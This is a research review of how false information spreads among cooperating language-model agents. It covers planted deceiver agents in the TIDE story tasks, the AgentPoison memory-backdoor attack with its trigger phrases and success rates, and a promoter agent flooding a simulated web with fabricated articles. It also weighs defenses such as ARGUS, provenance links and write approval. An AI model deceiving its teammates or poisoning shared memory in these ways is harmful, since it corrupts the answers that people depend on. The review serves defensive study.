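In the MINT debates, an uninformed agent could usually answer the ethics and WinoGrande questions by itself. But research teams often divide the evidence, so one agent reads the contract and another reads the amendment. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *When Truth Is Distributed* using TIDE, a framework in which five agents each see part of a story and must work out where an object ended up.

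In one of the 120 stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, but neither knows it is the last. Mason sees only the starting position and the move to the bottle. No agent alone can be sure of the answer, but the agents other than Hannah together have enough evidence to work it out.

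Each agent first gives a private answer, which may be "unknown". All the agents then read everyone's testimony and answer again. They then hold three rounds of public discussion, giving another private answer after each. In the deceptive version, one of the two witnesses to the last move knows the true location but argues for the previous location. Hannah, for example, claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

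Yan and colleagues ran every story in both versions with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, for a total of 360 runs per version. The table shows the final answers of the four agents other than the potential deceiver. A majority means at least three of them.

| Outcome | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
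| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| Majority for "unknown", or no majority | 22.50% | 42.22% |

Grok-4.5 was the most accurate model when all agents were honest and the least accurate when one was deceptive, so its skill at combining evidence did not protect it.

About 85% of the final gap in true majorities was present as soon as the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then reinforced whichever way the team was leaning, raising the share of true majorities by 10.83 points in honest runs and the share of false majorities by 15.83 points in deceptive ones.

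Yan and colleagues measured adoption in messages from the three agents who had not seen the last move. They counted a message as adopting a testimony if it cited the testimony and supported the same location. These agents cited the deceiver and the honest witness about equally often, but 70.7% of their messages adopted the deceiver's testimony and 25.4% adopted the honest witness's.

### An ambiguity in the stories

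The fall to 14.17% partly reflects how the stories work, because Yan and colleagues designed the deceptive version to leave two coherent possibilities. The object is in the true location if the deceiver is unreliable, and in the false one if the honest witness is. The agents know that at most one of them is unreliable, but they can't tell which from the evidence. "Unknown" is therefore a reasonable final answer, and a team that always gave it would have no true majorities.

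The false majorities are better evidence of a problem, because in those runs at least three agents chose the deceiver's location when they could have answered "unknown". But the deceiver's account still had an advantage, because in every story one or two honest agents had last seen the object in the false location, and their truthful reports seemed to support the deceiver. Hannah's story is also compatible with Lucas's, since he could have seen the turnip go into the pantry and missed a later move. Invented moves like this did more damage than the other two forms of deception, which misrepresented when an agent had seen the object or when a report had arrived.

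The notice-period team could face the same choice. If one agent reports the amendment's 60-day period and another reports the memo's 90-day period, a third agent that has read neither document might assume that the memo records a later change. The third agent could tell which period applies from the dates and legal status of the two documents, but only if it receives them along with the numbers.

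### After the deceiver leaves

In the main test, the deceiver kept arguing through all three rounds, so Yan and colleagues ran the 120 stories again with GPT-5.5 and removed the deceiver after the first exchange of testimony. When it left without saying anything useful, the other four agents still reached a true majority in 93 runs. When it left after giving false testimony, they reached one in only 37. In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them supported the location it gave.

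The outcome was close to that of the full deception, so the initial false statement caused most of the harm. Removing a compromised agent would not be enough if its messages stayed in the conversation. The team would also have to withdraw the false claim and anything based on it. Claims that persist after the conversation ends are even harder to withdraw.

Another test added three observers with no evidence of their own. When they only read the finished discussion, they reached a true majority in 32 runs, compared with the participants' 31, but settled on the false location in only 18, compared with the participants' 51. When they joined the discussion after each round, false majorities fell by 90% overall. True majorities also fell, and more runs ended without an answer.

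Yan and colleagues say this reduces risk but doesn't correct errors. Because the stories with a deceiver have two possible endings, an observer could hardly do better. A manager would also be better off hearing that the team had found two conflicting notice periods than being confidently told "90 days".

The observers' success is consistent with the verifier's failure because the two worked under different conditions. The observers spoke during the discussion, and the agents could answer "unknown". In the MINT debates, the verifier came at the end and an unresolved tie counted as wrong, so making the agents more cautious could not improve the score.

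### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Becker and colleagues found that misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other dissenters, but Yan and colleagues found that agents adopted false testimony more readily than true testimony. The experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Becker and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The misinformed agent has no instruction to deceive | The deceiver knows the truth and hides it |
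| Models | Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro, Grok-4.5 |
| What the other agents know | Often enough to answer alone | Only part of the story |
| What counts as adoption | An agent that disagreed takes over the answer | A message cites the testimony and supports its location |

Whether the agent intends to deceive probably matters less than one might expect, because the other agents read only its message, and an honest mistake can be worded exactly like a lie. A deceiver can keep defending its claim, but the test in which the deceiver left suggests that this adds little. Intent may still matter because Yan and colleagues designed each lie to fit the rest of the story, while a false document retrieved by accident may conflict with other evidence.

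The effect of model choice is harder to assess because the two studies tested no models in common. The newer models in TIDE were clearly susceptible to false documents, but the studies' tasks are too different to show whether these models were more susceptible than the older ones.

The distribution of evidence is a more likely explanation. Before reading the testimony, the TIDE agents answered "unknown" more than three quarters of the time, so they usually had no answer to defend and had to rely on another agent that had seen more. By contrast, an uninformed agent in the ETHICS debates was right more than 85% of the time without help, so it had good reason to resist another agent that disagreed.

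The two measures of adoption also count different events. Suppose an agent with no opinion accepts the false testimony on first reading and repeats it in three rounds of discussion. Yan and colleagues would count three adoptions, while Becker and colleagues would count none, because the agent did not first disagree and then change its mind. Most of the harm in TIDE occurred on first reading, which a measure of changed minds would largely miss. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a false claim can have little effect on an agent with a well-founded answer and a large effect on one that has nothing to compare it with.

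The agents on a team reading private contracts are honest, as in the MINT debates, but depend on each other for facts, as in TIDE. The closest comparison to the 90-day memo may be the run in which the deceiver spoke once and left, since a researcher agent also usually drops out after reporting its finding. A direct test would be to give an honest TIDE witness a false document and measure adoption in both ways.

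### Correcting messages on the way

A developer could check the messages that pass between agents instead of warning every agent. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this, called ARGUS, in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*. It needs no additional training. A corrective agent reads messages on selected channels and rewrites any that it considers false.

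ARGUS treats the team as a network of one-way channels between agents. Before the first round it has no messages to inspect, so it favors channels that lie on many of the shortest paths between agents. In a chain of four agents, A to B to C to D, the middle channel ranks first because it lies on four such paths, while the outer two lie on three each. ARGUS also tries to cover at least one outgoing channel per agent.

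On each monitored channel, the corrective agent checks the message sentence by sentence for doubtful claims and faulty logic, and compares these with its own knowledge. If it finds an error, it writes a correction with an explanation and fits this into the original message so that the recipient is more likely to accept it. It also guesses what false conclusion the misinformation is meant to support.

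That guess helps ARGUS choose which channels to watch in the next round. Each channel e receives a score:

$$\text{score}(e)=0.2\,T(e)+0.6\,R(e)+0.2\,F(e)$$

Here T is the channel's importance in the network, F is the number of messages it carried in the last round, and R is how closely its most suspicious sentence resembles the guessed conclusion. R has the largest weight, so a channel with few messages can move up the list if one of them repeats the false claim.

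Li and colleagues tested ARGUS on 108 tasks, such as planning how to add renewable energy to a national grid, with teams of three to six agents. They inserted false arguments into one agent's prompt, one agent's tool or a document database that all the agents searched. The database test included retrieval, unlike the two main experiments above. Without a defense, the attacks lowered the average task success rate from 87.47% to 67.70%.

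GPT-4o rated how strongly each final answer supported the false claim, on a scale from 0 to 10. Without an attack, the average was 1.28. The table shows averages across four models and includes a test in which the corrective agent received the correct facts in advance.

| Where the false text entered | No defense | ARGUS | ARGUS with the correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's prompt | 4.88 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
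| Shared database | 4.93 | 3.93 | 3.77 |
| One agent's tool | 4.24 | 2.77 | 2.54 |

ARGUS reduced the false claim's influence in all three cases, but the final answers still supported the claim far more than they did without an attack. ARGUS helped least with the shared database, where the score fell by about a fifth. Task success rose by 3.6 to 11.0 points depending on the model, with an average of 7.2.

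Giving the corrective agent the correct facts improved the scores only slightly, so lack of knowledge was not its main obstacle in these tests. One likely reason is that ARGUS corrects messages between agents, while an agent that reads a false document or a manipulated prompt has already taken in the false claim before it sends a message.

Two older defenses did less well overall. Asking agents to review their own work for possible harm raised task success by only 1 to 2 points. The second, G-Safeguard, cuts the connections of agents it flags as risky. It reduced the influence of false claims from a single agent's prompt or tool, but had almost no effect when the claims came from the shared database. Any agent could retrieve those claims, so isolating one agent did not remove the source.

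ARGUS is also less selective than its design suggests. In the experiments it monitored every channel except one, so most messages the team sends require an extra model call. Li and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and warn that too many interventions can lower task success. The four models they tested, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and GPT-4o also graded the results.

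The method's main limitation is that it relies on the corrective agent's stored knowledge. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts a model's stored knowledge, and say that false claims about changing, external information will probably need other defenses. A corrective agent could recognize a false statement about chemistry or a programming language, but it would have no basis for rejecting a false notice period of 90 days if the true figure appears only in a document it has never read.

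## What happens when all agents read the same source

A team can outvote one misinformed agent if the others have better information, but not if they have all read the same false document. If five researcher agents search an index that contains the supplier's 90-day memo, each may find the memo and report 90 days. Their matching reports would look like five separate confirmations even though they all came from one document.

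In common exposure, all agents that read the shared input receive the same faulty information, whereas in localized exposure only one does. This matters for voting, which works best when voters make separate mistakes. In Condorcet's classical jury model, jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors hear the same evidence, so their votes depend on the facts only through that evidence. *Jury theorems*, a chapter on this literature, concludes that in almost all real applications it is wrong to claim that huge groups are infallible.

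### Five agents and one bad document

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers and decide by majority. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$V_5(p)=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

With p at 0.8, this gives 94.2%. Now suppose that a bad document turns up 10% of the time and lowers the accuracy of any agent that reads it to 30%. If it strikes the agents independently, each is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If it strikes them all together, the result is

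$$0.9\,V_5(0.8)+0.1\,V_5(0.3)=0.9\times0.942+0.1\times0.163=0.864$$

or 86.4%. A single agent is right 75% of the time in both cases, so the gap of about three points arises only because the agents now fail on the same questions. More agents widen the gap.

| Number of agents | Bad document strikes independently | Bad document strikes all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 82.8% |
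| 5 | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 89.7% |
| 21 | 99.4% | 90.2% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 90.0% |

As the team grows, the middle column approaches 100%, but the right-hand column approaches only 90%, the share of questions with no bad document. At 21 agents, the right-hand column is slightly above 90% because the team still votes correctly on 2.6% of the questions with a bad document. In a much larger team, that percentage falls almost to zero.

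This limit applies only if the bad document pushes accuracy below 50%. If agents that read it were still right 60% of the time, adding more agents would help even if they all read it. The assumed accuracy of 30% is somewhat pessimistic. In Becker and colleagues' debates, misinformed agents opened with the intended wrong answer in 30 to 64% of cases, so a false passage may not always push accuracy below 50%.

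A developer who compares agents only in pairs could easily miss the problem. When all five agents read the same source, the correlation between any two agents' results in this example is only 0.12, but the chance that all five are wrong rises from about 0.1% to 1.7%. A unanimous answer is therefore a less reliable sign of correctness.

The example may also understate the advantage of separate sources. If a question has many possible answers, different bad documents might lead one agent to 45 days and another to 90, and the correct 60 could win with only two votes. A shared document, by contrast, steers the misled agents toward the same wrong answer.

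### Common and localized exposure in six workflows

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured both kinds of exposure on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia documents. They had a model rewrite part of an agent's input to include a small, fluent error, such as a changed name, date or quantity. In the common condition, every agent that read the shared input received the error, and in the localized condition only one agent did.

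Yu and colleagues tested teams of agents using three open Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a fixed number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. Under common exposure, a factual error lowered average accuracy across the workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Under localized exposure, the drop was only about 2 to 4 points. Common exposure did more harm in every combination of model and workflow.

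Even the largest model, which was the most accurate in every workflow when there were no errors, lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy under common exposure. The loss also depended heavily on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of exposure comes from the number of agents affected. In the five-agent example, giving the bad document to exactly one agent lowers the majority's accuracy from 94.2% to 86.5%, while giving it to all five lowers it to 16.3%. But separate sources also make it more likely that at least one agent reads a bad document. If each of five agents has its own 10% risk, this happens on 41% of questions, compared with 10% for a shared source. Yu and colleagues' figures measure the damage per incident, so they overstate how much a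 team would gain overall by separating its sources.

Applying these results to a shared retriever is also an inference, because Yu and colleagues inserted the errors directly into the agents' inputs. Agents that share an index often write different queries, so some of them may never retrieve the bad document. The ARGUS tests described earlier did include a search, and false text in a shared database influenced the final answers barely more than false text in one agent's prompt. Li and colleagues did not design the tests for this comparison, but the results suggest that sharing an index doesn't always expose every agent to the same error. The loss of 16 to 27 points is therefore a better guide to what happens once every agent has retrieved the error than to the effect of sharing an index.

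Some systems make it more likely that all the answering agents read the same bad document, because they pool search results. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) describes a design in which several agents each write their own query, and the software combines the results into one set of evidence for the answering stage. If there were five queries, each with an independent 10% chance of returning a bad document, the pool would contain at least one 41% of the time. The pool would also contain more genuine passages, which might help the answering agents notice a conflict.

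### Predicting how far an error travels

Testing every error in every workflow would take a great many runs, so Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to predict an error's effect from measurements of individual agents. They run each question twice, once with the original input and once with an error added, keeping everything else the same. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed. It scores factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task separately.

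REPA then estimates two sets of weights for each agent v:

$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}\approx A_v\mathbf{f}_v,\qquad \mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}}\approx M_v\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}$$

**f** lists the changes in the source and in messages from earlier agents, and A describes how they affect the agent's input. M describes how much of the change in the input appears in the output. A low value of M means the agent corrects or ignores most of the error. Because M covers all four kinds of change, it can also represent a factual error that leads an agent to hallucinate.

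Take an invented chain in which a searcher reports to a researcher, who reports to an orchestrator. To keep the arithmetic simple, it has only one kind of error. The searcher passes on 0.8 of any change in its input, the researcher 0.5 and the orchestrator 0.8. Half of the change in each message carries over into the next agent's input. If an error of size 1 enters only at the searcher, the change in the final answer is

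$$0.8\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.8=0.08$$

Under common exposure, the researcher and the orchestrator also read the faulty source directly. If this adds 0.5 to each agent's input, the researcher's input changes by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and its output by 0.45. The orchestrator's input changes by 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725 and its output by 0.58. This is about seven times the localized effect, although no agent has become more sensitive to its input. The error now reaches the orchestrator by three routes, and the shortest bypasses the two agents that would have weakened it.

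Yu and colleagues fitted the weights on one set of questions and tested the predictions on another. For the test questions, REPA received only the measured change at the source and the structure of the workflow. It ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output would change, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that linked the source directly to the final output reached only 0.47.

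REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of a change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. On questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its average error was 0.39. It is therefore more useful for deciding which of two workflows is more vulnerable than for estimating how much either would be affected. Its scores measure changes in content, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean the answer has a 58% chance of being wrong.

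The measurements are weakened because the scoring model did not judge blind. It received information about the inserted errors, though it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked how well language models score such changes, but they used a different procedure and acknowledge that the check does not validate the earlier scores. They also tested only Qwen models in fixed workflows. An agent that decides when to search again may not follow the route assumed in REPA.

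### Giving good evidence to one agent

Retrieval can also correct a team's mistakes. Yu and colleagues retrieved a packet of evidence for each question and compared withholding it, giving it to the agents that start the workflow, giving it to every agent, and giving it to one agent chosen with REPA. Compared with withholding the packet, giving it to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. It also beat giving the packet to the starting agents on all three models, and used fewer tokens.

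Giving the packet to a single agent used only 55 to 60% as many tokens as giving it to every agent. Accuracy fell by two points on the 9-billion-parameter model and by more than that on the 14-billion-parameter model, but rose by four points on the largest one.

The agents' inputs in this experiment contained no inserted errors. The 19-point gain therefore shows that evidence helps a team that would otherwise answer from memory, but not that it reverses the damage from a false document. The search conditions were also unusually favorable because Yu and colleagues had built the corpus from documents supplied with the questions.

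Sending evidence to one agent also limits how many agents read it if it is false. However, REPA chooses the agent by its estimated effect on the workflow, so false evidence might do more harm there than elsewhere. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether different models restore independence

Developers could try to make agents more independent by using different models, separate indexes or documents from different publishers. Each change prevents agents from sharing some faults but not others.

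| What differs between agents | Faults this can separate | Faults that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A mistake typical of one model | A false document, or a mistake that many models make |
| Index of the same store | A half-built or outdated index | A false or missing file in the store |
| Publisher | An error made by one newsroom | A false press release that all of them copied |

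*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of agents built on similar models and vulnerable to the same inputs. Mixing models from different companies may not prevent this, because they also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

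Newer studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

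A shared document can worsen mistakes that models already have in common. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that a wrong answer from an outside source is more persuasive if the model already considers it plausible. A false document that repeats a popular misconception could therefore mislead several different models at once.

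Mixing models can still help if the document does not mislead all of them. In the five-agent example, suppose all five read it but only three fall to 30% accuracy, while the other two stay at 80%. The majority is then right in 49% of those cases instead of 16%, and overall accuracy rises from 86.4% to 89.7%, about the same as if the document affected each agent independently. However, the two resistant agents need some basis for rejecting what they read, and they might have none if the document is a private contract.

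### Separate indexes of the same documents

Separate indexes help only with faults that occur during indexing or search. If one index is out of date, another may return the amendment. But if both cover a store that contains the false memo, either can return the memo. Likewise, two web search engines keep separate indexes but can both include the same false page.

Partial separation might improve accuracy in the five-agent example. If each agent's total risk stays at 10%, but half comes from a fault that affects every agent at once and half from separate faults, the majority is right 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% when all the risk is shared. As agents are added, accuracy would approach 95% instead of 90%. The gain depends on how many faults come from the index and how many from the documents, which a company would have to measure for its own store.

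### Different publishers, one origin

News articles can be used to measure how often apparently separate sources are copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were close copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher because the sample left out many of the matching articles. They also labeled 150 matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated content, and 27 were false matches, mostly caused by standard text such as login pages.

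Another experiment tested whether models treat copies as separate confirmations. The models judged false claims about invented people, so they could not check the claims against memory. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Same copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
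| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, became far more likely to believe a claim after reading copies of a report, and the note made no significant difference to them. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash already believed nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but went too far, rejecting every true claim as well. Under a correct reading of the note, the three reports should have counted as one, and Pro accepted 64% of false claims when it read a single report with no note.

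Kawada and Kellis found that most of their models gave exact repetitions much less weight than simply adding up the messages would predict. Their results may differ from those of Metales and colleagues because of the models, or because Metales and colleagues attributed each copy to a different outlet. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims. A false report attributed to several outlets may therefore be more dangerous to a team of agents than one that is obviously repeated.

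Software can group copies before the agents read them and pass on only one report per group. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. For phi4, the share of false claims accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% when the false claims spread through plain copies, and to 14% when a model had reworded them. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

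Simply counting the groups and requiring two of them is much less reliable. The detector links 92% of lightly edited copies to their original. If someone publishes ten such copies, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1-0.92^{10}\approx0.57$$

and the missed copy then counts as a second, apparently independent source. Sending more copies increases that chance.

Rewording is harder to detect because the copy may share few phrases with the original. The detector based on matching text caught none of 600 articles reworded by three language models. A second test looks for names, dates and figures that the earlier article did not contain, since an independent reporter usually adds some. It caught 81 to 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it recognized just 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press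 release, because journalists usually add details. Neither test catches two publishers that agree on a false claim and write separate articles about it.

In the notice-period case, a spreadsheet and a legal summary might both give 30 days because an employee copied the figure from the 2021 contract. Neither would add evidence beyond the contract itself, even if different agents found them in different indexes. The signed amendment alone would outweigh all three because it changed the notice period.

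## False claims saved in shared memory and retrieved again

Agents can also copy an outdated figure such as "30 days" themselves, because many systems save the conclusions of one job in a memory for use in later ones. The memory is shared if several agents read from and write to it.

### How one contract becomes three sources

Searching a memory works much like searching documents, except that a model wrote most of the text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 retrieves related memories, shows them to a language model along with new messages, and indexes any new memories the model writes. In one run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns.

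*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, puts the loop into two equations:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before each session, the system uses the request to retrieve entries from shared memory. After the session, it saves material from the session's record to the same memory. Because the retrieved entries influence what the agent writes, an old error can be saved again in new words.

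Suppose the company's agents use a shared memory and work on three jobs in the same year.

| Job | What the agent reads | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| January, contract review | Clause 14.2, without the amendment | "The supply contract has a 30-day notice period" |
| March, supplier overview | The January note | "Either side can leave on 30 days' notice" |
| June, renewal calendar | The March overview | "To leave by December 31, send the letter by December 1" |

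When the manager asks in September about the notice period, the search returns all three entries. They come from different agents and different jobs, and no two use the same wording, so they look like three sources that agree. They are also newer than the 2024 amendment, so a search that favors recent text would rank them above it. Each agent accurately reported what it read, and nobody deliberately inserted false information.

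### Two attacks from 2024

Early research on the problem concerned deliberate attacks. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, altered one agent so that it argued for false claims in a group chat. They then stored 1,000 chats, only one of which concerned the claim being tested, and had honest agents answer questions using retrieved excerpts. The agents gave the false answer to between 18.5% and 50.7% of factual questions, depending on the model, the question set and the number of excerpts. These figures are for cases in which the claim had already spread among the agents in the stored chat, and the models were small.

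Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, instead put malicious examples directly into an agent's memory or document collection. The search returned them when a request contained a phrase the attacker had chosen. With less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, the search returned a malicious example in 82% of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%, which fits the retrieval rate better than the success rate of the whole attack.

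### How often later agents repeat a saved error

More recent studies also cover unintended errors. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses the term "memory contamination" for the buildup of invented facts in an agent's memory, where one bad entry can mislead the agent each time it retrieves that entry. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were prone to shared false memories, especially on ambiguous or specialized subjects.

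In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a false claim enters a shared memory. Six agents worked for six rounds on fictional scenarios, and a separate model then answered questions using only what they had saved. When the memory held one false entry and no true one, this model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of tests. When the agents had saved nothing, it always declined to answer.

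Adding a true entry alongside the false one helped a great deal, with only 15% of 160 answers giving the false claim alone, although another 46 gave both versions. When three or more false entries appeared beside a true one, the share giving only the false claim rose again, to 42%. That figure seems to rest on 32 answers at most, but this condition is the closest match to a search that returns the amendment together with the three saved notes.

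Li and colleagues also tested the loop by stopping the agents from reading the shared memory while still letting them write to it. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false entries across 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. The agents had mostly been repeating errors already in their original sources. The software saved every claim in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the extra agreement would help false claims pass a rule that counts supporters.

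### Search over pages that agents have written

The web can work like a shared memory if agents publish their conclusions and other agents find them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of this with a small searchable web. One agent promoted a made-up claim, such as that a pop group had a new member, and published a supporting article every round. Five honest agents searched the web, exchanged messages, kept private memories, and published an article whenever they accepted the claim.

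Without any of this material, the ten models tested accepted at most 9.1% of the 540 claims. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. In tests on two small models, removing the promoter halfway through changed acceptance by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, probably because the articles and memories remained.

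Search had the largest effect. With Qwen3-8B, web search alone led to 85.0% acceptance, compared with 27.5% for messages alone and 6.6% for private memory alone. An agent without messages or search results had almost nothing false to remember, so the 6.6% figure doesn't show that memory is safe.

As in Li and colleagues' test, the honest agents' own articles added little. Acceptance was 84.4% when they published and 83.1% when they never did, so the promoter's articles were enough without them. In a separate test with ten search results, a single fabricated article led to 88.1% acceptance, and five or more led to at least 98.0%.

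As with the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, no page on the simulated web contradicted the false claims, which made them easier to accept than false claims about a well-documented subject. The experiment also can't show how much of the real web is machine-written, or how often a normal search returns machine-written text.

Yu and colleagues then tried to correct the agents. A general reminder to judge the evidence independently lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labeling the original background pages as official lowered it to 83.4%. Publishing refutations after the promoter had left lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. In a company, though, a correction sent to today's agents would not reach an agent that is deployed next month and reads the old memory.

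### Limiting what agents can save

A memory system can label each saved conclusion as derived, so that later agents can distinguish another agent's note from a source document such as a contract. Software has to add the label because agents may not. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Qwen agents never declared that a claim came from the shared memory. Software can log every entry an agent retrieved, but it can't always identify which one the agent restated.

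A system can also use source labels to decide what to save. Li and colleagues tested a rule that saved a claim only if it had fresh support from a source labeled authoritative and no source contradicted it. The final model then repeated false claims in 6 to 9% of tests, compared with 22 to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer. But the rule saved only 13 to 48% of the true claims, and it relied entirely on the labels being correct. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labeled as coming from an official register, the final model repeated the claim in 70% of tests.

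Rules that required two independent sources admitted only 5 to 13% of the true claims, and a larger share of the false ones. In the notice-period case, such a rule would exclude "60 days" because only the amendment gives that figure. Merging duplicates is less strict, but it would turn three wrong notes into one wrong note. When Li and colleagues used mem0, which merges duplicates, the memory contained false claims about as often as before.

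Write permissions restrict which agents can add to shared memory. Some systems already enforce them, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). A company could let agents save freely to private notes but require approval before anything enters the shared store. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested several approval rules on 120 conclusions from their own project's agent runs and reports, 67 of which people had judged safe to save. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

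| Approval rule | Saved automatically | Unsafe among those saved | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| Also check whether the support is independent | 31 | 1 | 83 |
| Send every claim without independent support to a person | 61 | 2 | 59 |

The second rule saved only 30 of the 67 safe conclusions without human help. The third was almost as accurate and saved 59, so the more elaborate check added little. Both rules take a lot of human work if someone has to review half or more of what the agents try to save.

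ConsistencyGate runs a different check before saving, and it cut contamination by 31.8% and 26.6% on two sets of real conversations. Most of the facts it lost were ones the conversations had only implied. This check, too, looks for invented facts, so it would probably not catch the January note, which is an accurate report of clause 14.2.

### Links to the source and expiry dates

If every saved note links to clause 14.2, an agent can see that three notes share one source. The link should also record the version of the source, so software can flag the note when the source changes. *MemShift* (2026) compared three formats for moving memories between systems. All three record where a memory came from, but only one can record the version of the source document. That field is optional, and there is no rule for what should happen when the version changes.

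Even checking the contract's version number would not reveal the notice-period error, because the amendment is a separate document and the 2021 contract never changed. The system would need a link from the amendment to clause 14.2, and links from that clause to every note based on it.

It could then retire the notes without deleting them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps old versions for audits but leaves them out of normal searches. MemClaw, the memory service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also tracks which version of an entry is current, where the entry came from, and who may read it.

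Expiry dates remove old entries even if nobody notices that a source is outdated, but an error can persist if it is copied into new entries before the old ones expire. If each entry expires after 90 days, the January note disappears in April, but the March overview lasts until June and the June calendar until September. To prevent this, a derived entry should expire no later than the earliest-expiring entry it came from. The March overview would then disappear in April too, and the June agent would have to search the contracts again.

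That new search might return clause 14.2 without the amendment, as the first one did. Expiry also removes correct notes, so a short limit makes agents repeat work they had done properly.

### Why deleting the original leaves the error in place

If someone notices the mistake and deletes the January note, "30 days" stays in the memory because the March and June entries are separate records. Deleting the 2021 contract would not remove those entries either.

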